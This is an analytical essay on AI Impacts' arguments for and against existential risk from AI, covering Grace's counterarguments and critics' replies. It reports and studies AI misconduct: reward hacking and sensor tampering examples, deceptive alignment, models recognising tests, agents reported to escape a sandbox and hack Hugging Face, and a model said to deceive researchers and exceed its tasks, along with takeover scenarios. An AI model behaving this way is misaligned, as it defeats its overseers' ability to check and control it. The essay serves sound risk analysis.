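# AI Impacts' Arguments For and Against Existential Risk from AI

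## What the AI Impacts page says and how it weighs the evidence

AI Impacts is a research project that studies the long-term effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* entry. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI. Grace, whose background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, leads the project. She is now the only researcher on its staff list, which also includes eighteen past contributors, Christiano among them.

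AI Impacts breaks large questions about AI into smaller ones until they are small enough to answer. Grace's usual example is a study of how good cotton gins were just before Eli Whitney's, which bears on whether technologies advance in jumps. The project publishes its answers on a wiki. *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?* is the hub page for the first question on the wiki's front page. It summarizes arguments on both sides and links to longer articles about some of them.

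An existential risk, in the broad sense, is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of the value of the future or human control over it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) prefer to reserve the term for extinction, since most of the debate about AI concerns extinction. That narrower definition would exclude a scenario Grace described to Daniel Filan in a July 2021 interview, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, because AI doesn't drive anyone extinct in it. In her scenario, AI systems trade with people and never steal anything. People get a bit richer and live on one planet until the sun kills them, while the AI systems take the rest of the universe and do nothing there that any human values. By Grace's count, humanity has then lost nearly everything it could have had.

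### The basic case, 2021 to 2026

The central argument, which Grace calls the basic case, concerns superhuman AI. She uses that term for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The argument has three steps.

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they tend to bring about some outcome. One reason is money: a system that can take an instruction and use whatever means are at hand is worth more than a set of tools that a person has to wield.
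2. Their goals will probably be bad by human standards. Training might, for instance, produce a system with arbitrary goals of its own that has worked out that it should hide them from its trainers.
3. Such systems will take control of the future, because more capable actors tend to gather resources, whether they trade for them or steal them. This could happen in a sudden catastrophe or slowly.

Grace discussed the argument and its weak points with Filan in 2021. She then set out the "holes" she saw in it as sixteen counterarguments in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 31 August 2022). The post was a step towards the wiki pages, which she still hadn't finished when she appeared on Hear This Idea's 2023 podcast episode *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. She explained there that she had wanted feedback, and that putting the more provocative parts in a blog post would make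 the wiki pages easier to write.

She last edited the hub page on 15 July 2024. On 13 August, she and Nathan Young published a separate piece on the AI Impacts blog, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, with polls on which argument readers found most compelling.

The hub page's text had not changed by January 2026, and a companion page on the malign-agent scenario still bore the July 2024 date in July 2026. Meanwhile, Grace and Korzekwa (2025), with several co-authors, published AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. In April 2026 Grace posted two essays on the project's blog. In one, *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) argues that people wrongly treat mass unemployment and extinction as separate worries, when in likely scenarios they would arrive together.

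### Inside the hub page

The page opens with a notice that it is "under active work and may currently be incoherent or inaccurate". Directly below, AI Impacts concludes that the balance of evidence suggests AI poses a substantial existential risk, though none of the arguments it knows of is conclusive. Grace told Filan that she puts the takeaway at the top of every page so that readers can take it and leave, but readers who do that here will miss how tentative the rest of the page is.

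The basic case on the hub page makes weaker claims than the version in the 2022 post. The 2022 post says that any given superhuman system is likely to have goals, whereas the hub page says that *some* advanced systems very likely will, that their combined goals "may be bad", and that there is therefore "some chance" that the future goes against human welfare. This version is easier to defend but establishes less, and many people who think the whole worry is overblown could accept it.

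AI Impacts sorts the arguments into four scenarios. The most extensively argued is that malign AI agents control the future, meaning systems with goals humans would reject and the skill to achieve them. In the second, AI gives power to bad human actors. Terrorist groups today can draw only on the few talented people who share their cause, but that limit loosens once they can buy skilled thinking for any purpose. AI Impacts adds that almost anyone who suddenly gained unprecedented power might do something regrettable with it. In the third, AI labour produces new weapons or other hazardous technologies, and an accident or misuse causes a disaster that no one wanted. In the fourth, AI could intensify destructive competition, which rewards whatever behaviour survives, even when every party dislikes the result.

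AI Impacts gives several arguments a short grade, labeled "apparent status". One is that humans dominate other animals through superior intelligence, so a more intelligent "species" would come to dominate humans. AI Impacts grades this argument somewhat suggestive but apparently invalid, because intelligence and dominance do not generally go together among animals. Another argument is that people will lose control because AI will be so much faster and more competent than they are. AI Impacts grades it "suggestive", but objects that owning software far more capable than oneself does not generally leave a person powerless.

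The software objection seems weak because experience with spreadsheets, which have no agenda, is little evidence about AI agents that act in the world to pursue their own interests. Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, distinguishes these agents (her "guys") from tools that in effect think, and she expects companies to build the agents because they are worth more.

The grading is also patchy, and the warning at the top of the page is fair. AI Impacts judges that the bad-actor arguments raise the chance of disaster "but not massively", and gives no verdict on accidents or competition. It grades the basic case on a companion page, *Scenario: malign AI agents control the future*, where it calls that case the most suggestive of the arguments, though not watertight. The hub page's one-sentence conclusion, that "this scenario" seems plausible but not guaranteed, nearly copies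 a line from the malign-agent part and doesn't mention the other three scenarios.

Some of the evidence isn't about a particular scenario. In a large survey by AI Impacts, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5 to 10%. AI will also have very large effects, which is some reason to expect danger. Any existing risk would be worse if AI improved in a sudden jump, or if it accelerated its own improvement once it contributed to AI research.

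AI Impacts also lists two general counterarguments. One is that few concrete scenarios are both plausible and realistic. The project has tried to address this with workshops where people write stories about the future and critique each other's. Grace told Hear This Idea that the participants often got sidetracked by the writing and had little time for the criticism, which would have tested the stories' plausibility. The other counterargument is about priors, and the verdict depends on it.

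### Extinction is rare, so how much evidence is enough?

AI Impacts writes that nobody should put a high probability on an initially unlikely outcome without clearly reliable reasoning. The argument rests on four claims: human extinction is a rare event, extinction by uncontrolled AI strikes many people as absurd, none of the reasoning for it is rigorous, and nobody has tested this style of reasoning empirically. The first two claims affect the prior, meaning the probability a person gives the danger before hearing the arguments, and the last two affect how much the arguments should change that probability.

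AI Impacts takes the point seriously enough to say of the malign-agent scenario that its likelihood depends strongly on one's prior "on arbitrary risks being sufficient to destroy the world". Bayes' rule shows how strongly. State the prior as odds, the chance that the danger is real against the chance that it is not. Then multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't:

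posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Two people who agree about every argument on the page can still disagree about whether catastrophe is likely, because they started with different probabilities. Suppose the evidence is 100 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Someone who starts at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, and multiplying by 100 gives 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. Someone who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 100 to 9, or about 92%.

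| Prior | After evidence 10 times likelier if the danger is real | After evidence 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

AI Impacts is mostly justified in calling the risk "substantial", as long as the prior is not tiny. The counterargument weighs against a *high* probability. A 9% chance of losing everything is not high, but it is still alarming, and most people would call even a 1% chance substantial. A demand for strong evidence can therefore defeat the claim that AI will probably destroy humanity without defeating the claim that the risk deserves serious attention. To reject the second claim too, a sceptic needs a prior closer to one in a million, or the arguments for the risk must be very weak.

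The arguments for danger may well have little force. A likelihood ratio of 100 is high for informal reasoning. Suppose that, if AI were perfectly safe, there would still have been a one in ten chance of clever people coming up with an equally persuasive case for danger. Then the case can be at most ten times likelier in a world where AI is dangerous, because no probability exceeds 1. The complaint about untested reasoning is therefore a reason to cap the likelihood ratio, whatever the prior.

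People disagree about what to compare AI with when setting the prior. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in a class with electricity and the internet and objects to treating it like a separate species. Electricity transformed the world without ending it, so this comparison gives a low prior. Grace's essay on "new guys" takes the opposite view. She argues that earlier technologies did not bring a large supply of cheap thinking at the same time as strategically relevant agents whose values nobody knows. She doubts that any one of these changes would be an extinction risk on its own, but worries that the new agents will control most of the new thinking.

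The historical record cannot settle this. Anyone who looks back will find that humans have always survived, whether the dangers were small or large, and almost none of that history includes advanced AI. Asking people for their estimates does not help much either. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, cites a 2023 survey on existential risk in which the wording of a question changed respondents' estimates by a factor of 750,000, far more than evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would change them.

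The features that set AI apart from ordinary technologies, chiefly that it may be an agent with alien goals, are also premises of the basic case. Someone who raises the prior because AI is like a new species, and then raises the estimate again because AI agents might have bad goals, counts the same consideration twice. People therefore can't really settle on a prior before weighing the arguments, and much of the dispute over the basic case is about which prior to choose.

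The arguments themselves can also be double counted. AI Impacts warns that they are not independent lines of evidence and may be several ways of describing one situation. The combined likelihood ratio for two arguments A and B is the ratio for A times the ratio for B *given A*. If B only restates A, the second ratio is 1. If three arguments each have a ratio of 5 and are independent, their combined ratio is 125, which raises a prior of 1% to 56%. If they overlap completely, the combined ratio is only 5, and the same prior rises to about 5%. The basic case and the arguments from superior intelligence and loss of control all assume that AI will be far better than people at thinking and that people will then stop steering events, so all three fail if that assumption is wrong. Their combined ratio is surely closer to 5 than to 125.

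The scenarios combine differently because they are separate routes to disaster. Their total probability is the sum of their individual probabilities, minus any overlap. AI Impacts gives no probability for any of the four and no prior, so nobody can check how it got from its grades to "substantial".

### Three popular objections that the page omits

The counterarguments on the hub page are the kind forecasters think of. Critics in newspapers and magazines tend to raise other objections, and Swoboda and colleagues set out to reconstruct the three they thought most common there. They posted their paper in January 2025 and published it in the March 2026 issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*. None of the three objections appears on the hub page. The paper does not separately address the hub page's argument from rarity, although it quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calling the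 danger very unlikely and speculative.

The Distraction Argument holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI does now. Such talk supposedly feeds hype and investment, gives technology executives more say in the debate, and lets companies and politicians focus on the future. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for this. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the argument predicts. These few cases from 2023 and 2024 show that the distraction is not automatic, but they can't show that it never happens. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. AI Impacts still has a good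 reason to leave this objection out, because its page is about whether the danger is real, and a real danger can also be a distraction.

The Argument from Human Frailty comes closer. Its first premise is that AI endangers humanity only through human failings, such as carelessness, malice or bad regulation. Since there are already good reasons to work on those failings, the conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues object that researchers who work separately, none of them reckless, might together produce something dangerous, which would make the first premise false. If the defender replies that failing to coordinate is also a human failing, then every technological harm comes down to human failings and the premise doesn't help anyone decide what to do. They add that finding out which failings matter may itself require studying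 takeover scenarios. AI Impacts accepts half of the Argument from Human Frailty without naming it, since two of its four scenarios involve bad actors and accidents. But it does not conclude that the malign-agent scenario needs little attention of its own.

The most important omission is the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could destroy anyone, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction and then fail to switch it off, and they could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. The argument directly challenges the claim that AI systems will have the power to get their way against human will, which the hub page asserts in a single line. AI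 Impacts does keep objections to particular arguments in its linked articles, so the omission may be partly due to how the site is laid out.

Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are close to worthless, because it could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They think the checkpoint before it exists is better, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

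Their doubts about the early checkpoint are the more convincing part of the reply. The rest depends on their definition of a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain, which almost immediately implies that humans cannot stop it. But Grace's basic case starts from systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and it is far from obvious that one of those could beat every attempt to turn it off.

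## Would advanced AI have goals that are dangerous to humans?

Grace's 2022 post makes six counterarguments to the first two steps of the basic case, that superhuman AI will have goals and that those goals will be bad. Two concern whether AI will be goal-directed enough to be dangerous, and four concern whether its goals will be bad enough. She presents each as a gap, a step that lacks support, though someone may still find it. She also describes what the world might look like if each gap matters. Four years later, readers can compare some of these descriptions with what happened.

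### How goal-directed does a dangerous system have to be?

Grace describes a range of systems. At one end is a thermostat, and a little further along is a thermostat that also controls the windows. At the other end is a utility maximizer, an agent that always does what scores highest on one fixed measure of outcomes, given its beliefs. A maximizer with the goal of keeping a room at 68 degrees would rebuild the house, pay for research and found a mining empire if that improved the odds. Almost any goal is dangerous in such an agent because more resources would make it easier to reach, and even agents with compatible goals can conflict over resources. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could settle for red cubes, but not if there is too little energy for both projects.

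No physical system can be a perfect maximizer, since the calculations are intractable. Grace argues that a system could fall far short of this and still be useful. She imagines a machine made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as one that moves its body north whenever it is in the hallway. With enough good rules, it would reliably tidy a house, but it would never search for new ways to do so, and none of its rules would lead it to improve its own thinking. Grace calls such systems weak pseudo-agents.

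Grace also suspects that buyers may prefer less agentic systems, even though a system that works out its own strategy is convenient. If maximizers cause catastrophes when their goals are slightly off, they should also cause smaller problems in everyday use, and customers will notice. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. A commenter replied that effective altruist employers seem to look for staff who do the latter. Grace expects the market to settle on a moderate level of agency, though probably more than is good for society, because some of the side effects fall on people other than the buyers.

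A system might still drift towards maximizing on its own. Coherence arguments hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards and so has a reason to fix them. Grace accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it always makes preferences more coherent. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and lowers their value to that of pears, its preferences still run in a circle. She thinks such useless repairs are probably rarer than useful ones. Her other counterargument about goal-directedness is that all the pressures towards it are finite and unmeasured, and nobody knows how much goal-directedness a disaster requires.

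Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who wrote a long reply to the post, think the case for danger doesn't depend on utility maximization. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, whatever goes on inside it. The danger then depends on how hard the objective is. Driving a car across town takes no strange plans, but a system that reliably does something all of humanity has been unable to do must, almost by definition, find a new and strange way to do it. Many such ways involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives harder. Winning an election, for example, is harder when the other party has a powerful AI placing its ads.

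This is a good answer to the tidying machine, whose rules cover only what its designer foresaw, but a weaker argument that new routes will be dangerous. A system that proves a new theorem has also found a new route, and that route may consist entirely of mathematics. But Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that even a theorem-proving system could use money to hire assistants or pay for computing. Jenner and Treutlein accept that safe routes exist. They claim that nobody knows how to keep a system to those routes once the objective is hard enough, and they admit that their sense of "hard enough" rests on fuzzy intuitions. Their argument therefore doesn't answer Grace's complaint about missing measurements.

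Her picture of a world where the measurements favour safety has become less realistic. In that world, demand is mostly for systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about, and fairly agentic systems are a small part of the economy. AI companies now compete to sell agents. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model's planned selling point was that it would handle tasks better without human help.

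The picture of weak pseudo-agents has proved more accurate. In it, AI systems trade stocks, make films and try to make Walmart profitable, and they seldom do anything shocking, which still describes most commercial use. The clearest exception came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Seetharaman, a reporter, wrote on 1 September that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences. A machine running on fixed household rules would not have broken out and hacked another company. The break-in doesn't show that the agents were anything like utility maximizers, but Jenner and Treutlein's argument doesn't depend on that.

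The episode also bears on the claim about buyers. Unpredictable agents did cause problems for OpenAI, as Grace said they would. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in August that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. But in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, with extra safeguards. So far, misbehaving agents have led to more precautions, and there is little sign that customers or companies are choosing less agentic systems.

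### How close do an AI's values have to be?

Around New Year 2023, Grace said in the newsletter *Future Matters* that one gap in the case felt important to her, which was how close people would get if they tried to give AI human values. She thought it plausible that they would get close, compared with how much humans' values differ from one another. Later that year, she said on the podcast *Hear This Idea* that she felt most hopeful about this part of the case. She wasn't very hopeful overall, and put the chance of catastrophe at 7% in the newsletter and 19% on the podcast.

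Grace's argument starts from the fact that people's values differ. They cover a range, and even one person might end up at different places in it depending on how their reflection went. For any one person, an AI with values inside that range is no worse than a future run by other people. Incentives can also get agents with a wider range of values to behave acceptably, which is how society copes with most of its evil members. Grace thinks this wider range shrinks for more capable creatures. She describes a world where this gap in the case for AI risk matters, in which someone who heard a system's intentions couldn't guess whether it was an AI or a human.

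Some small errors are certainly harmless. Let *U* be the true value of an outcome and *U′* the proxy that the AI maximizes. Suppose that the two never differ by more than ε for any outcome at all. If *s\** is the best outcome by the true measure and *s′* is the one the AI picks, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s\*) − ε ≥ U(s\*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the AI picked *s′* to maximize the proxy score. The proxy can overrate *s′* by at most ε and underrate the best outcome by at most ε, so maximizing it loses at most 2ε. If human and AI values differ in this way, Grace is right.

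Jenner and Treutlein agree, but they expect a different kind of error, in which the proxy is nearly perfect in familiar cases and completely wrong in a few others. Their main example is a system that hacks the sensors people use to check on it. For instance, an AI that runs a chemical plant and is scored using the plant's safety sensors could tamper with them to raise its score.

| Plan | True value | Sensor score |
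|---|---|---|
| Thorough repair | 90 | 89 |
| Quick repair | 89 | 90 |
| No repair | 40 | 41 |
| No repair, and tamper with the sensors | 0 | 100 |

For the three honest plans, the score is within 1 point of the true value. An AI that considers only those plans picks the quick repair and loses 1 point of true value, which is within the limit of 2. If it also considers tampering, it picks tampering and loses 90 points.

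The average error hardly reveals the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, and the sensors are off by 1 on 999 of them and by 100 on the tampering plan. The average error is then about 1.1. Training on ordinary cases reduces something like this average, but the guarantee depends on the largest error. More data, which Grace expects to bring AI values closer to human ones, helps only if it includes the rare cases and people label them correctly. People may mislabel them, because successful tampering looks good to them.

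The size of the loss also depends on how thoroughly the AI searches. A system that looks at 10 of the 1,000 plans at random has a 1% chance of finding the tampering plan, while one that looks at all of them will find it. So Grace's two lines of defence support each other. A weak pseudo-agent with a flawed proxy may be safe for years, but the same proxy could be disastrous in a system good enough to find new plans.

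### Noses, faces and the "faciest possible" image

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that value is fragile. He claims that leaving a single component out of a description of human values may make the result worthless. Without boredom, for example, the ideal future might be one excellent moment repeated forever. Grace objects that this is a strange meaning of "fragile", because showing that values don't survive having a component set to zero is little evidence about the effect of small errors.

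She compares values with faces. A face without a nose looks terrible, but image generators don't leave out noses. Almost none of the faces on a website of AI-generated portraits looked odd to her, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Writing values down may have seemed closer to the plan in 2009, when Yudkowsky wrote his post, but modern AI learns from examples and picks up details nobody could have listed.

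Nate Soares, who also works at the institute, answered that an AI asked for the "faciest possible thing" produces something that doesn't look very human. An image model can contain a discriminator, which scores how real a picture looks. Searching for the image with the highest possible score often produces a mess that happens to have all the features the discriminator scores highly. Soares worries that a powerful AI would optimize for its idea of a good world in the same way, with similar results.

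A commenter, cfoster0, thought the question about the "most face-like" image was confused. Image generators turn random numbers into pictures, so the phrase most naturally means the picture produced by the most probable numbers. The commenter tried this with a well-known generator and got an ordinary face. It is possible to search for the image that maximizes a judge's score, but people don't use these models that way. Another reader replied that an AI with an objective pursues the best result by its own standard, and the most probable result may be useless, just as the most probable essay is not the best one.

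Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection, that agents don't choose plans by maximizing how strongly their own concepts are activated. For example, he has an idea of an awesome relationship, but he isn't searching for the partner who would activate that idea as strongly as possible. His values serve to affect the world, so a plan to trick them would not appeal to him.

Turner's point seems right about how a person or a trained AI chooses, and it weakens the simple version of Soares's answer. But training can still cause the problem. When developers reward a model according to a grader's score, training reinforces whatever scores well, including tricks that the grader misses. The model can learn these tricks without having high scores as a goal.

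The analogy to faces also makes the problem look easier than it is. Jenner and Treutlein note that a face generator only has to produce more of what is in its training data, whereas an AI meant to outperform people has no examples of superhuman performance to copy. Ronny Fernandez adds that people are excellent judges of faces but not of worlds. An AI that learns to judge plans as people do will miss the same flaws that people do.

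### Understanding human values and having them

Grace's version of the genie story illustrates the case for optimism well. The genie of folklore takes a wish literally, whereas hers watches someone enjoy many trips to a café and then arranges another. Current AI is much closer to hers. In 2023, her interviewer on Hear This Idea had already noticed that ChatGPT usually understood what he meant even when he didn't spell it out. The old fear that a machine would be too literal-minded to understand a request now looks mostly wrong.

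A system can understand what people want without wanting it too. Bales and colleagues describe two ways training can go wrong. In one, developers reward the wrong thing. For example, an AI learned to win points in a boat-racing game by steering in circles instead of trying to win the race. In the other, the reward is fine, but the AI learns a habit that only works in training. One system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Understanding its designers doesn't by itself keep a system from failing in either way, because training may still reinforce the unwanted behavior.

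Deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides arbitrary goals from its trainers in order to pursue them later, would be worse. Grace concedes that if this happens, her hope that AI values will end up close to human ones probably fails. She has doubts about the mechanism, though. The AI is usually supposed to play along to avoid being destroyed, but training alters it whether or not the trainers like its behaviour. It would have to know which alterations it preferred, which requires a detailed understanding of its own workings. She also notes that language models reason better when they write out their reasoning, which suggests that they would struggle to maintain a second, hidden train of thought.

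Evidence from 2026 bears on both doubts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, covers "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its written chain of thought about how it will be graded. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports that Paul Christiano said in November that AI systems can notice a test and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. Christiano is Grace's co-founder and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

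Some of this evidence supports Grace. The metagaming that OpenAI describes takes place in text that people can read, as she would have predicted. A model also has to understand its graders well to tailor its behaviour to them, which supports her view that AI learns what people want. But this is a clear case of a model understanding what people want without sharing their goals. It doesn't prove deceptive alignment, because a model can tailor its behaviour to its graders without any plan for later, though it does mean that models have one of the abilities such a plan would need.

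A model's ability to recognise tests also makes good results less reassuring. Suppose an honest model passes a safety test 95% of the time, and a deceptive one that can't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of honesty by 4.75. If the deceptive model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by less than 1.06, so it is almost no evidence of honesty. OpenAI cautions in the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

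Failures are easier to interpret. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, writes that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Grace describes a world where AI values come out close to human ones as one where "We basically get what we trained for", but OpenAI presumably did not intend to train a model that deceives its researchers.

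Still, the company caught the problem and held the model back. We would expect this from Grace's argument about incentives and from the ordinary engineering practice of testing a product and fixing it. Jenner and Treutlein fear that this practice will fail at some point, either because nobody notices the bad results or because methods that work up to a certain level of ability suddenly stop working. The practice worked for GPT-6.1 Astra, but a fully deceptively aligned model would have tried to pass the tests, so this case is little evidence of whether testers could catch one.

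Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals make the decisions and people can't stop them. He put the risk for the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes an equally grim talk on alignment by Geoffrey Hinton, who hosts the lectures.

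In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano predicted that fixing reward hacks (tricks that earn a high score without doing the job) and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. He did not think that any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The chemical plant example suggests why these predictions could both be true. Better graders remove the errors that today's models find, but a more capable model searches further for those that remain.

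### Would short-term goals be safe?

Grace's last counterargument about goals is that an AI with bad goals might still have no reason to take over if its goals concern only the near future. Similarly, a person trying to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the afternoon raising money for better chess training. Humans plan years ahead but rarely a century, so developers may have little reason to build systems that plan that far ahead. Natural selection would favour systems with long-term goals because they try to last, but she thinks human preferences could easily outweigh this effect. Animals with long-term plans might survive better, yet there are many cows because people like to eat them.

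Jenner and Treutlein reply that even goals only a few years away may give an AI reason to take over the world. If an AI could do so within a year, which they think overestimates the time required, then taking over could be the natural way to achieve a goal three or four years away.

The strength of this reply depends on how likely a takeover is to succeed. Suppose an AI with a five-year horizon would achieve 1 unit of its goal per year by doing its job, for a total of 5. A takeover attempt would use up the first year, then yield 10 units in each of the remaining four years if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The attempt's expected value is 40 units times the chance of success, so it beats doing the job if that chance is above 12.5%. With a one-year horizon, the attempt is never worthwhile. An agent that cares only about finishing this afternoon's task is therefore fairly safe, at least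 with respect to this motive, but one that cares about a company's profits over five years is safe only if a takeover attempt would probably fail.

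## Could AI with bad goals take control from humans?

AI systems with bad goals are an existential threat only if they can get their way. The third step of the basic case is that they can, and people often explain it by starting with animals. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* expands the hub page's argument that a more intelligent "species" would dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this argument when he has only two sentences to explain the danger, though he calls it very far from airtight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks why chimpanzees never flicked humanity's off switch. He answers that humans foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent AI would be much better at this.

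Most of the remaining ten counterarguments in the 2022 post are about whether greater intelligence brings this kind of power.

### Intelligence and power

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of today. Fetching water could take Alice a whole day, while Bob can order drinks from other continents. Bob's advantage comes from the discoveries that generations of people shared and saved, and from banks, messaging and other ways for strangers to coordinate. Little of it comes from his own intelligence. Modern geniuses live much like everyone else, so we shouldn't expect a lone AI with a human-level mind to achieve much through intelligence alone.

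Unlike Alice, though, an AI can read the internet. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, which would make them stronger competitors than a comparison of individual minds suggests. Her argument still holds where power requires other people's permission. Bob's power depends on whether people employ him, pay him and listen to him, and they may refuse to do the same for an AI. An AI whose owners collect its earnings doesn't get richer by working.

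The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 is some evidence against relying on permission, since OpenAI's agents got into systems that nobody had given them access to. But getting into one company's computers is very different from holding property or political office.

Grace also points out that elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. AI Impacts adds that a calculator does sums better than any person but doesn't dominate people, and an essay in Noema says that humans are the only species its writers know to have driven a less intelligent one extinct. These examples refute the claim that intelligence always brings dominance. They are less reassuring about AI, because elephants want little that gnats have, whereas humans tend to prevail when they want the land that other animals live on.

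*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives another objection, that powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out and most colonies eventually became independent. This is a better analogy for conflict, but both sides are human.

Among people, intelligence seems to be a modest advantage. Grace cites a rough estimate that someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and she notes that Mensa is not a major force in the world. She responds to the objection that people are too alike for such comparisons to mean much with an example from chess. The best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, she says, while the gap between amateur and random play may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800.

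A commenter answered that chess ratings depend heavily on practice, and cited a correlation of about 0.24 between cognitive ability and chess performance, which would account for only 6% of the variation. The commenter added that skill in a particular field does bring huge advantages, and that elected politicians, for example, are probably far better at politics than the average person. Skill in a particular field seems the more relevant comparison, since developers can train an AI in whatever skills they like.

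Grace uses the Manhattan Project to illustrate how limited a single mind's contribution can be. The project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. If a society makes better weapons by putting 100,000 people to work, an AI somewhat smarter than one person should not be able to do the same alone.

Her argument holds up arithmetically as long as there is only one AI. Three years of work by 100,000 people is 300,000 person-years, which would take an AI with the output of ten people 30,000 years. But 100,000 copies of that AI could do it in under four months if thinking were the only bottleneck, which it wasn't, because the project also had to build factories. Grace notes a different exception in a footnote. If the best mathematicians can solve problems up to level 9 and nobody can solve level 10, an AI that is only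 slightly better than they are could solve level 10 and so surpass all of humanity.

### Competing with people who have AI too

Grace argues that an AI agent should be compared with a person who has the latest AI tools. An art-making agent would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of late 2022. She expects agents to keep an advantage in quick tasks, where using a tool is a nuisance. For example, someone who can multiply in their head may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone can use a calculator for a large financial decision. She therefore imagines a world in which people still use tools for big, one-off tasks such as advanced science.

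One commenter disagreed because of Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If AI does a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does its part 100 times as fast as a person would, but a person still does 10% of the original work, the whole job goes only about 9 times as fast. An agent that needs no person goes 100 times as fast. If the person's share is 0.1%, the team works about 91 times as fast. Grace is right about decisions that need one human signature, but wrong about work that needs a person at every step. The person's share could also shrink until the person is approving plans they don't understand, which would remove most of the safety without slowing the work.

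Grace thinks distrust will also limit the use of AI agents. Employers can't verify an AI's goals, so even one that works well is risky to use, and people may prefer a slower combination of humans and tools. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with this, though companies still compete to sell agents. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, thinks distrust will protect people only temporarily, because once AI systems can start their own companies, they will need to trust only one another, and some may be copies of each other.

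AI may also have limited room to improve on human performance, which Grace calls headroom. Nobody can beat a perfect player at tic-tac-toe, and if forks are already 95% as good as they can be, no designer can make them more than about 5% better. Weather is chaotic, so even a brilliant forecaster may not be able to predict it much further ahead. In the world she describes, advertisements get better but customers soon become more resistant to them, and brilliant virtual prosecutors face equally brilliant virtual defence lawyers. Science has a brief golden age, after which progress stays extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, which excludes medicine.

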